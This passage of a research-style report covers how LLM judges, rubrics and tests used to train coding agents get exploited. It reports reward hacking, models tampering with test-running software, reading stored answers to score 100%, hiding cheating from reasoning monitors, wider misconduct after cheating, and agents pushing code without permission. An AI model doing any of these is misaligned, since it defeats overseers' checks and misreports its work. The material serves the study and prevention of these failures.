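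Chi and colleagues then trained a reward model on human votes and recordings, without showing it any code, and used it to train a 9-billion-parameter website builder. Its websites built successfully 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.3% for a builder trained with a reward model that saw only code, and had 35.7% less code. Another automated judge, again not people, rated the new builder's websites better than the original model's.

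Even with recordings, judges get about three in ten preferences wrong. In one test, a reward model that saw recordings but no code predicted 73.2% of votes on games, 66.4% on brand and marketing sites, and 64.3% on consumer products. A few minutes of play can reveal that a game is broken, but the choice between two working shop pages probably depends more on taste. A larger reward model helps only a little. Going from 4 to 27 billion parameters raised accuracy on games from 70.2% to 71.4%.

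Each pair of websites also has just one user's vote. Another user might have chosen differently, so it isn't clear how many of the remaining errors a better judge could avoid.

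## What happens when agents are trained against a flawed judge

In those comparisons, the judges assessed recordings of computer-use agents that had never trained against them. Training against a judge changes the work it evaluates, because the agent learns to produce more of whatever earns a reward, including failures that the judge wrongly accepts. A judge that is accurate when training starts can therefore be wrong most of the time by the end.

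Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of its ordinary attempts, and a judge assesses them all correctly. In 1% of all its attempts, the agent does nothing useful but confidently reports success, and the judge accepts 90% of those reports. Each round of training changes the frequency of each kind of attempt in proportion to how often it was rewarded. If the ordinary attempts don't improve, the mix of attempts in this invented example changes as follows.

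| Rounds of training | Share of empty attempts with a confident report | Success rate according to the judge | Actual success rate | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 11% | 10% | 99% |
| 1 | 8% | 17% | 9% | 93% |
| 2 | 45% | 46% | 6% | 60% |
| 3 | 88% | 80% | 1% | 21% |

The judge is the same in every row. Real training takes many smaller steps and also improves the ordinary attempts, which can slow or prevent the takeover. But the judge's scores rise whether the agent improves or exploits a flaw, so developers need another measurement to tell which is happening.

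### Weak and strong judges in training with rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI made such a measurement in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their tasks were medical and science questions with written answers, not runs in an executable environment. But they used GRPO, which developers also use to train agents, and their judge checked criteria one by one, as judges do with rubrics for software patches.

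Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained against either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the weak judge agreed with a panel of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The strong judge agreed with the panel on 92% of both. The panel took no part in the training.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel models rejected. For example, if the judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 39, the rate is 39%. A single dissenting panel member removes a case from the count, so the true rate of wrong credit is probably higher.

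| Training judge | Wrongly credited, medical | Wrongly credited, science | Change in overall quality, medical | Change in overall quality, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% | -2.26 | -1.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend | -0.95 | -0.31 |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the model was mostly learning how to get credit it hadn't earned. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did the same on the medical questions. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

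Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of these mistakes, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. If a rubric for the duration bug required a patch to "handle every unit and reject unknown ones", it might credit a patch that did only the first. In another 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. The mix hardly changed during training, so the model mainly triggered the same few mistakes more often.

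The last two columns of the table give the change in quality on a seven-point scale, as judged by the panel models when they compared the trained model's answers with the original model's without seeing the rubric. Quality fell even with the strong judge. On the medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model for 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model for 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

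A likely cause is that 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 9% depended on whether claims were true or on leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. A better judge can't solve this problem, because it applies the same incomplete rubric more faithfully.

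No people compared the final answers, so the evidence for the drop in quality also comes from models. However, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the panel agreed with experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other. They trained only one model per setting, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

### Which flaws training finds

Judges have many flaws, and training exploits only some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which. A model can't learn to exploit a flaw unless it sometimes produces the kind of answer that the judge wrongly accepts. They therefore multiplied how often the model produces each kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it:

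exposure = N × p × a

Here N is the number of answers per training step, p the share of answers of that kind, and a the judge's acceptance rate for them. Suppose the model writes 256 answers per step. If one kind of empty answer makes up 3% of them and the judge accepts 60% of those, the exposure is 4.6 rewards per step. If another kind makes up 1% and the judge accepts 90%, the exposure is 2.3. The model should learn to produce the first kind sooner, even though the judge accepts a larger share of the second.

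The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems against seven judges. They considered 14 kinds of answer with no mathematical content, such as stray symbols or stock phrases. The model exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The flaw it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six and the highest frequency in only two.

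A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the model would exploit it. Before training, one judge was 97.9% accurate and another was 93.3% accurate, yet on hard problems the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one. The more accurate judge accepted empty answers much more often, a flaw that accuracy on ordinary answers hardly measures.

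All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which follows from how GRPO calculates advantages. A fake answer that earns the only reward in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 0.58 if it is one of six rewarded answers. This adds to the damage false positives already do on difficult agent tasks, where there are few real successes to reward.

Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune the model on the bad answers first. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers were of this kind, and training it without that fine-tuning led to no exploitation within 300 steps. A model that almost never produces a bad pattern is fairly safe from learning it, at least in a short run. This may be less reassuring for agents, which have many more ways to act than a model answering a mathematics question.

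Bad habits can also become more frequent because they tend to appear in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge one known bias at a time and recorded when a 4-billion-parameter model began to exploit it. On instruction-following tasks, the model exploited a preference for certain words from about training step 116, but a preference for answers that praise themselves only from about step 478. The favoured words were slightly more common in good answers, so rewarding good answers also made those words more frequent, whereas self-praise was more common in bad answers. In two of the eight combinations of bias and task, the model never exploited the bias.

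### How much a better judge helps

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared judges of different strength on school mathematics. Each judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for a model with half a billion parameters on 200 problems not used in training. Each judge's AUC, the ranking measure used for SWE-RM, is from before training.

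| Judge | AUC | Solutions accepted, before and after | Solutions correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
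| None (reward for the correct answer) | – | – | 33% → 32% |

Every judge accepted more solutions after training, while the share of correct ones stayed flat or fell. Weaker judges tended to be fooled more. Across all 12 pairings of model and judge, the rank correlation between a judge's AUC and how thoroughly the model fooled it was -0.69, where -1 would mean that better judges were always fooled less. Size was not the only factor, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge did much worse than the Qwen judge of the same size.

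The last row shows that this small model didn't improve even when rewarded for correct answers, so the judges can explain its decline but not its lack of progress. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by about five points, but no judge produced a clear gain.

The solutions that fooled the best judge looked like honest mistakes. One added up the pictures that three children had drawn, and every step was right until the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41. A person skimming it could easily miss the error too.

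Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged. Wang included one smaller judge and saw no sign that its relative weakness mattered, but it solved the problems about as well as the model it judged, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when an agent becomes much more capable than its judge.

### False violations in a booking system

*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case in an executable environment. The environment is a simulated flight-booking service with a database, eight tools and 20 rules for the booking agent, such as quoting prices only in US dollars. The booking agent stayed fixed, and the model being trained was an auditor that posed as a customer and earned rewards when the agent broke a rule.

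Programs checked 16 of the rules by reading the tool calls and the database. The other four required some interpretation, so an LLM judge helped check them during training. One of these four required the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before changing anything.

During training with GRPO, the judge's reports of confirmation rule violations rose from 133 to 302. The researchers later wrote a program to check the same rule, and it verified none of these reports. The auditor had learned to hold conversations that the judge misread. When the researchers tested this auditor, only nine of the booking agent's 470 tool calls held or booked a flight, so the agent rarely did anything that required confirmation.

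Two people also labelled 208 cases involving the four judged rules. They agreed with each other almost perfectly (kappa 0.985), but the judge matched their verdict in only 39.6% of cases. Reading a few dozen cases before training would probably have shown that the judge was too inaccurate to use.

The damage was limited because programs checked most of the rules. When Mishra and colleagues rescored everything with programs, the best auditors' coverage fell from 12 of the 20 rules to 11, and the ranking of methods didn't change. The false reports didn't increase when the researchers trained with DPO, which teaches a model to prefer the best attempt in each group to the worst. This may be partly because DPO uses only the order of the rewards and not their size, but one comparison isn't enough to tell. The two annotators were also co-authors, and a program may miss violations that depend on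 meaning.

### A judge that overfits

Developers often adjust a judge's instructions until it agrees with human labels, but the judge can then overfit those labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. It matched the reference score exactly for 80% of the 15 software directories used to tune it, but for only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

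Those figures imply agreement of about 41% on the 39 directories outside the tuning set. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, though. Engineers scored only the 15 directories in the tuning set, and another model, calibrated on their scores, scored the rest. Some of the disagreement may therefore be between two models.

Wahi's system also shows that exploitation can occur without changing a model's weights. To improve agents, the system repeatedly rewrote their prompts and kept the versions that scored best. In a contract-review task, one rewrite added words the judge rewarded to every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding problems in contracts. In another case, a data error had marked a faulty contract as acceptable, and the system deleted correct tax rules from the agent's prompt to match that label.

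### From reward hacking to other misconduct

An agent that exploits its reward may also behave worse in situations unrelated to the exploit. Anthropic reported this in 2025 in a model trained in the coding environments the company uses to train its products. The researchers had first given the model documents describing ways to cheat in such environments. Once the model began cheating, its scores got worse on all six tests of other misconduct, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious people.

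In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with openly available models. They trained four models on contest programming problems whose grading had three deliberate weaknesses. When the researchers described the weaknesses in the prompt and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them in most settings. When information about the weaknesses came only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models didn't.

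Wider misconduct was much less consistent. In the four runs where models learned to cheat after reading the documents, average misconduct ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of it came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rate reached 65% in the worst run. For two of the four models, the documents had increased misconduct before any reinforcement learning, so cheating can't explain all of it.

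In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 without the documents or the hints. They used varied coding environments with exploitable grading, and both models found the weaknesses themselves. The models also cheated more in new environments, including a chess game against a strong program, but showed almost no additional misconduct on Anthropic's six tests. Adding a prompt that called cheating "profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable" reduced the cheating only briefly, and it didn't lead to wider misconduct either.

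The same two models did develop wider misconduct when the researchers fine-tuned them on examples of bad behaviour. One possible explanation is that models in the other studies learned from the documents to see cheating as part of a bad character, while models trained with reinforcement learning alone learned a set of tricks. Yudelson and Ivanov also acknowledge that their training may have been too weak or too short.

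Based on the three studies, an agent trained with exploitable checks will probably cheat more on similar tasks. Whether it will misbehave more generally seems to depend on the model and on the text about cheating in its training data. The setting without documents is closer to what happens when a developer overlooks a flaw, but ordinary training data may also contain descriptions of reward hacking. The flawed checks in all three studies were mainly tests and grading programs rather than LLM judges, so it isn't known whether exploiting an LLM judge has the same effects.

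### Training on written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and the reasoning sometimes openly mentions a plan to cheat. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, regard monitoring this reasoning as a valuable but imperfect way to detect intended misbehaviour. Google has published evidence that training on a model's written reasoning, such as by having a critic penalize these plans, can backfire.

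Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), examines an existing training run that had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Language associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total amount of cheating also rose by 26%, unmentioned cheating became about four times as common.

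In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating at about the same rate throughout, so the direct pressure probably caused the decline in open mentions. It was a small run and not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But the result gives developers a good reason to keep their critics from rewarding or penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning, since doing so may remove one of the few ways to notice that another critic has failed.

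Other training choices can have a similar effect. Golechha and colleagues found that models cheated without mentioning it more often when training penalized them more strongly for drifting from the original model.

### Stronger judges, programs and human audits

Using a stronger judge is the most direct remedy, and it clearly helped in the rubric experiment. But strong judges cost more to run, and when the rubric was incomplete, training with even the strong judge made the model's answers worse. Before choosing a judge, developers can also measure how exposed training would be to the judge's errors by sampling answers from the agent and testing what the judge wrongly accepts.

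Fixing only the most exposed flaw may not be enough. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a fixed rule, and each time the model exploited another. In three of the runs, they had correctly predicted which pattern it would exploit instead.

Programs can overrule a judge, or replace it wherever the rule is exact. In the system Wahi describes, an LLM can reject a proposed change to a prompt but can't approve one that a mechanical check has rejected. These checks and automatic reversals stopped 13 changes in about 50 rounds. But some failures had no mechanical fix, such as a judge that treated a stray semicolon as more serious than an illegal three-year contract term.

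Grading programs have flaws too. Yudelson and Ivanov varied the tests in one environment so that no single trick would defeat them all, but both models still did so by interfering with the software that ran the tests. Checks therefore need to run where the agent can't change them, which is why LEGO-RL and similar systems isolate the grading from the agent's attempt.

Developers can also keep some tasks out of training and test the agent on them. If the same judge scores these held-out tasks, the test detects memorized answers but not a flawed judge. In the rubric experiment, the weak judge's scores rose on new questions too. Wahi recommends planting a few cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score reveals cheating. An accidental case of this kind exposed agents that had scored 100% by reading stored answers. Without access to those answers, the score was 68.1%.

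Mahmoud and colleagues propose another warning sign that requires no second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how likely the model is to write those answers with and without the rubric. As training teaches the model what the rubric requires, the difference shrinks. When it stopped shrinking, the panel's scores had also roughly stopped improving, although the weak judge's scores were still rising. A developer could stop training at that point. This signal can't detect faults in the rubric, though, because it measures progress against the rubric itself.

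To find those faults, someone has to examine the work without relying on the rubric or the judge. People can do this for a small sample of attempts, even when they can't label them all. If 5% of rewarded attempts are actually failures, a random sample of 60 rewarded attempts has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure (1 - 0.95⁶⁰). If only 1% are failures, the chance is 45%. An audit of this size can detect an exploit once it becomes fairly common, but will often miss it while it is still rare.

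The audit sample has to come from the current agent, because checking its early attempts can't show what it learned later. It should also include some attempts the judge rejected, in case the work was good. None of these studies tested how often people would need to repeat such an audit to keep a long training run from going wrong.

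## METR's study: maintainers review patches that passed the tests

The research organization METR (2026) carried out a human audit of this kind for coding agents, asking maintainers of open-source projects whether they would merge AI-written patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. After METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewers, the merge rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the test score. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

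### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

METR recruited two maintainers of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one of the documentation tool Sphinx and one of the testing tool pytest. Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The agents used five models from mid-2024 to late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of the agents' patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged.

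Each patch appeared on GitHub as a pull request, the usual way to propose a change. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written it, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style or recognized an old patch from their own project. Some conditions favoured the agents, since METR removed leftover debugging files from their patches and asked the maintainers not to insist on new tests. But the maintainers couldn't run the project's automated checks, and knew only that the patches had passed a set of tests.

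METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 issues, and they found valid patches for only one issue.

### Adjusting for inconsistent reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 32 of the 47 human patches (68%), although the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. This correction is right if reviewers accept a good patch 68% of the time, whoever wrote it, and never accept a bad one.

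The average gap between tests and maintainers was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. If a is the average test score and m the average merge rate, then

a - m = 34.9

a - m / 0.68 = 24.2

Solving these equations gives the approximate averages behind METR's result.

| | Passed the tests | Maintainers would merge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the adjustment | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.9 points |
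| After the adjustment | 57.6% | 33.4% | 24.2 points |

The maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the patches that passed the tests (22.7 / 57.6), or 58% after the adjustment. The adjusted rejection rate is 42%, so "roughly half" slightly overstates it.

The 68% baseline is also uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and about 30 points with a baseline of 81%, so it is substantial either way.

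Fussiness over details doesn't seem to explain the gap. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and METR repeated the analysis counting any patch rated above 80% as a success. The agents' scores were still only about half as high as their test scores. The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so it is impossible to tell whether the larger gap there reflects the project's standards or the reviewer's own.

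### Why maintainers rejected patches that passed

The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its code was poor. METR shows the share of rejections for each reason only in a chart, but The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of them to basic functional errors, so many rejections were about more than style.

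An automated critic could catch some of these faults more easily than others. The examples below are invented patches for the duration bug.

| Reason for rejection | Example | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Core function | "1h30m" works, but "1h30m15s" still loses its last unit | One more test |
| Damage to other code | A change to a shared table of units makes another function print the wrong unit | Tests of that function, or a comparison of its output before and after |
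| Quality, by general standards | The patch copies the table of units instead of reusing it | A rubric or textual critic that has read the repository |
| Quality, by the project's preferences | The patch raises a standard Python error where the maintainers want their own | A rubric, once a maintainer has stated the preference |

Model-written tests and rubrics could help with the first three, although they also contain mistakes. For the last, a critic can sometimes infer the preference from nearby code, but it can't determine whether the maintainers would reject a patch over it.

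*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of a maintainer's standard can be automated once someone has written it down. FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 projects spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing criteria for an acceptable patch and marking some as blockers, which a patch must meet. Ordinary tests check behaviour, and commands check that the project builds and follows its formatting rules. A program can limit which files the patch changes and by how much. An LLM judges qualities such as readability and design.

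In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a C++ program's warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For multi-line warnings, it used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to standard error. The output is the same as if every line had used the function, so a test of the output can't catch this. But if someone later redirects `LOG_WARNING()`, only the first line of each of these warnings will go to the new destination. A good critic might have pointed out this risk, but it was the maintainer who decided that it was a reason to refuse the patch.

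METR's agents also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually receive comments and revise their work. A critic that wrote such comments might get many of the rejected patches accepted, especially those with only quality problems. METR thinks better prompting could also solve many of these problems, but the study didn't test critics or better prompting.

### Evidence on newer agents

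Even the newest model in METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is several generations old. Patches from newer models in the study tended to have less serious faults. Maintainers accepted few more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many that would once have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Merge rates also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. That evidence is weak, because the difference shrinks and loses statistical significance when the analysis includes only the best model at each time.

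The study also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when the tests judged success and 8 when maintainers did. METR warns that the estimates are unstable because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, noted that even a tenfold gap closes quickly if capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, agents would need 8 to 16 months to progress from 8 minutes to 50 by the maintainers' standard. They would get there between mid-2026 and early 2027, although their test scores would also have risen by then.

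Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) provides the closest evidence on current models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Grok 4.7 28.6%. These scores aren't merge rates, because an attempt scores zero if it fails any blocker and otherwise earns the weighted share of the criteria it meets. At least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's attempts must therefore have passed every blocker, and the true share may be much higher. The tasks are also harder than METR's, where the human patches changed about 17 lines on average. For FrontierCode, maintainers wrote the criteria but didn't review each patch.

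Many of the new criteria cover requirements that the instructions don't state but that an agent could infer from the code. For example, the instructions may describe a bug in one function when a similar function has the same bug. A critic with access to the repository could find this kind of omission without any information about the maintainers' preferences.

A maintainer's approval isn't a perfect standard either. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and reviewers often found that the merged version missed edge cases. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same projects. When they were merged, the ones that later needed a fix looked nearly the same as the rest.

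Maintainers' everyday rejections of pull requests can be even harder to interpret. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) looked at pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output. The maintainers usually gave no reason, and some said only that the code looked AI-written. METR's maintainers had to give reasons and didn't know who wrote the code, so their decisions are better evidence about the code itself. Developers who train on ordinary merge decisions don't have these safeguards.

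### Tests that reject good patches

Tests can also reject patches that solve the problem. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the faults they reported. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they required behaviour that the task didn't mention. A further 5.1% had other faults.

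One task is to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct patch fails if it gives the function another name. Another task comes from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three bugs. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

Such faults are hard to notice from outside. The research institute Epoch AI had confidently estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed, well below the 16% that OpenAI found without examining every task.

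Models can still pass some of these tests because they have memorized the original change. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't explicitly mentioned in the task. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's report on the second audit, describes how models and people divided the work of auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks.

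| Stage | Who did it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of all tasks | An automated pipeline that read the instructions, tests and earlier attempts | 286 flagged |
| First review of the flagged tasks | AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final decision | 200 broken (27.4% of all tasks) |
| Second review of the flagged tasks | Five engineers per task | 249 broken (34.1% of all tasks) |

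The engineers formed their own view of each task before reading the pipeline's analysis. They disagreed with the agents most about tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the pipeline hadn't flagged, so the true total may be higher than either count.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. By then, the best models had reached 80.3% on the benchmark. Even by the agents' lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so these models must have passed some broken ones.

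### Faulty tests as a reward

A faulty test used in training can change the agent's behavior, as well as distort its score as it would in a benchmark. Suppose the hidden test for the duration bug requires the exact error message "unknown unit: x", which neither the issue nor the repository mentions. The agent writes four correct patches, and only one happens to use that message. That patch gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so training discourages three correct patches because of their wording.

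Some of these accidents may cancel out over many tasks. But an agent could also learn habits that regularly help it pass tests, such as adding behaviour that nobody requested in case a test checks for it, and a maintainer might well reject the patch for that. If the original project was in the model's training data, reinforcement learning could also favour remembering the old fix over working one out from the task.

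*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such errors are in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks taken from GitHub. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examined every relevant check in the tests. When either model suspected a check of being unfair, coding agents wrote a reasonable alternative fix and ran the tests on it. The check counted as unfair only if it rejected that fix. By this standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks had a test that rejected correct fixes. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the suspect checks without knowing the verdicts, and in 33 cases both agreed that the detail the check required wasn't available to the agent.

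Developers often discard tasks that their model never solves because they assume the tasks are too hard. In a sample of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, 74% of those that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved had such a faulty test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. For one task from the Python library Moto, adding a sentence that stated the missing requirement raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

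The harm to training comes from faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves, because GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt fails. These tasks supplied about a fifth of the groups that the model could learn from, and discarding the unsolved tasks doesn't remove them.

The researchers then trained the model on either the original tasks or an equally large and difficult set of audited ones. The model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, averaged over three runs. Replacing only the never-solved tasks did not produce a similar gain. The improvement is modest, but it came from better tasks alone, and models did most of the auditing.

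Tests that accept bad patches were harder to deal with. Among the distinct patches that passed, 26.1% broke something that had worked before, and another 37.3% were of uncertain quality. Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught about a quarter of the bad ones. Training with these tests apparently didn't teach the agent to avoid the faults, because they lowered its reward during training about as much as they did when applied to patches by an agent trained without them. Its scores on held-out tasks didn't detectably change either.

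*Arctic-SWE* (2026) strengthened the tests for 4,889 tasks and compared training on those tasks with the old and new tests. After 250 steps, the agent had mastered 40.9% of the tasks with the original tests but 29.0% with the stronger ones, because attempts that hadn't fixed the bug no longer earned the full reward. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Arctic-SWE* also reports that the stronger tests produced better agents, but from single runs. Zhang and colleagues scored their own agents only with tests, so their experiment can't show whether maintainers would accept more of the patches.

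## OpenHands and Cursor: learning from the people who use coding agents

METR had to recruit maintainers to review patches for its study, but companies that run coding agents see users make similar judgments all day during normal use. A user who merges the agent's code, deletes half of it or replies "revert that" is judging the work. In March 2026, two companies described how they turn this behaviour into training signals. OpenHands, which develops an open-source coding agent, trained a critic to predict how much of the agent's code users would keep. Cursor trained its Composer model directly on users' responses and could release a new version every five hours.

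### Cutting conversations into segments

In a benchmark, the agent gets one request and works alone until it submits. Real users ask for a change, look at the result, correct it and then often ask for something else. If the project eventually merges the code, it's hard to tell which parts of the conversation helped.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, therefore cut OpenHands conversations into segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declares that it has finished. If a user asks for a fix to the duration bug and, after the agent finishes, replies that "5x" should still raise an error, that reply begins a new segment.

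Where they could, the researchers traced the commits (saved sets of changes) in a pull request back to the segments that produced them. They then calculated what they call code survival:

survival = lines still present in the final merged change / lines added or modified in the segment's commits

If a segment's commits contain 100 such lines and 70 of them are in the final version, its survival is 0.7. Using the merge decision instead would give every segment behind the pull request the same label, including any whose code the user threw away.

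Code survival is still a rough measure. If the user renames a variable throughout the agent's code, the affected lines count as lost even though the logic is unchanged. Code deleted a week after the merge counts as surviving.

The larger problem was that few segments had any label. Of the 151,837 segments, only 5,349 (4%) had a survival label and 6% had a merge label. To learn from the rest, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 model annotate every segment for 24 behaviours. Thirteen are faults of the agent, such as misunderstanding the user's intent or skipping tests. Nine describe the user's next message, such as whether it expresses frustration or asks the agent to undo its work. The other two are infrastructure failures. Models had proposed the behaviours after comparing successful and unsuccessful work. Human experts then merged, split and redefined them, but the paper reports no human check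 of o3's annotations.

On benchmarks, these behaviours predicted failure well. Attempts with insufficient testing succeeded 14 to 21 percentage points less often than other attempts. In real use, insufficient testing made no detectable difference, but success rates were 13 points lower when users asked to undo the work and 5 points lower when the agent misunderstood their intent.

Some faults were associated with higher success in real use, including risky actions taken without permission (5 points higher). One of o3's examples of a risky action was pushing code to a project's main branch, and code already pushed there may be more likely to stay. User frustration had no detectable relationship with success. Evidently people often keep code from a session that annoyed them, so code survival can't be used to measure satisfaction.

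### One critic trained on both kinds of label

The critic started as a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. It reads the record of a segment and predicts the probability of each behaviour and of success. Training corrects its behaviour predictions on every segment, but its success predictions only on segments with an outcome label. Because one model makes both predictions, learning to recognize a misunderstood request can also help it predict which code will survive. The critic takes about one second per segment, compared with 17 for o3.

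The table compares critics trained on different labels. The first column of figures shows AUC, the ranking measure used for SWE-RM, on real outcomes. The second shows the success rate when the critic picks one of eight attempts at a SWE-bench Verified task, counting only the 148 tasks on which some attempts succeeded and others failed.

| What the critic learned from | AUC on real outcomes | Success rate of chosen attempts |
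|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attempts only | 0.45 (survival), 0.48 (merge) | 45.6% |
| Merge labels | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merge labels and behaviours | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Survival labels | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Survival labels and behaviours | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

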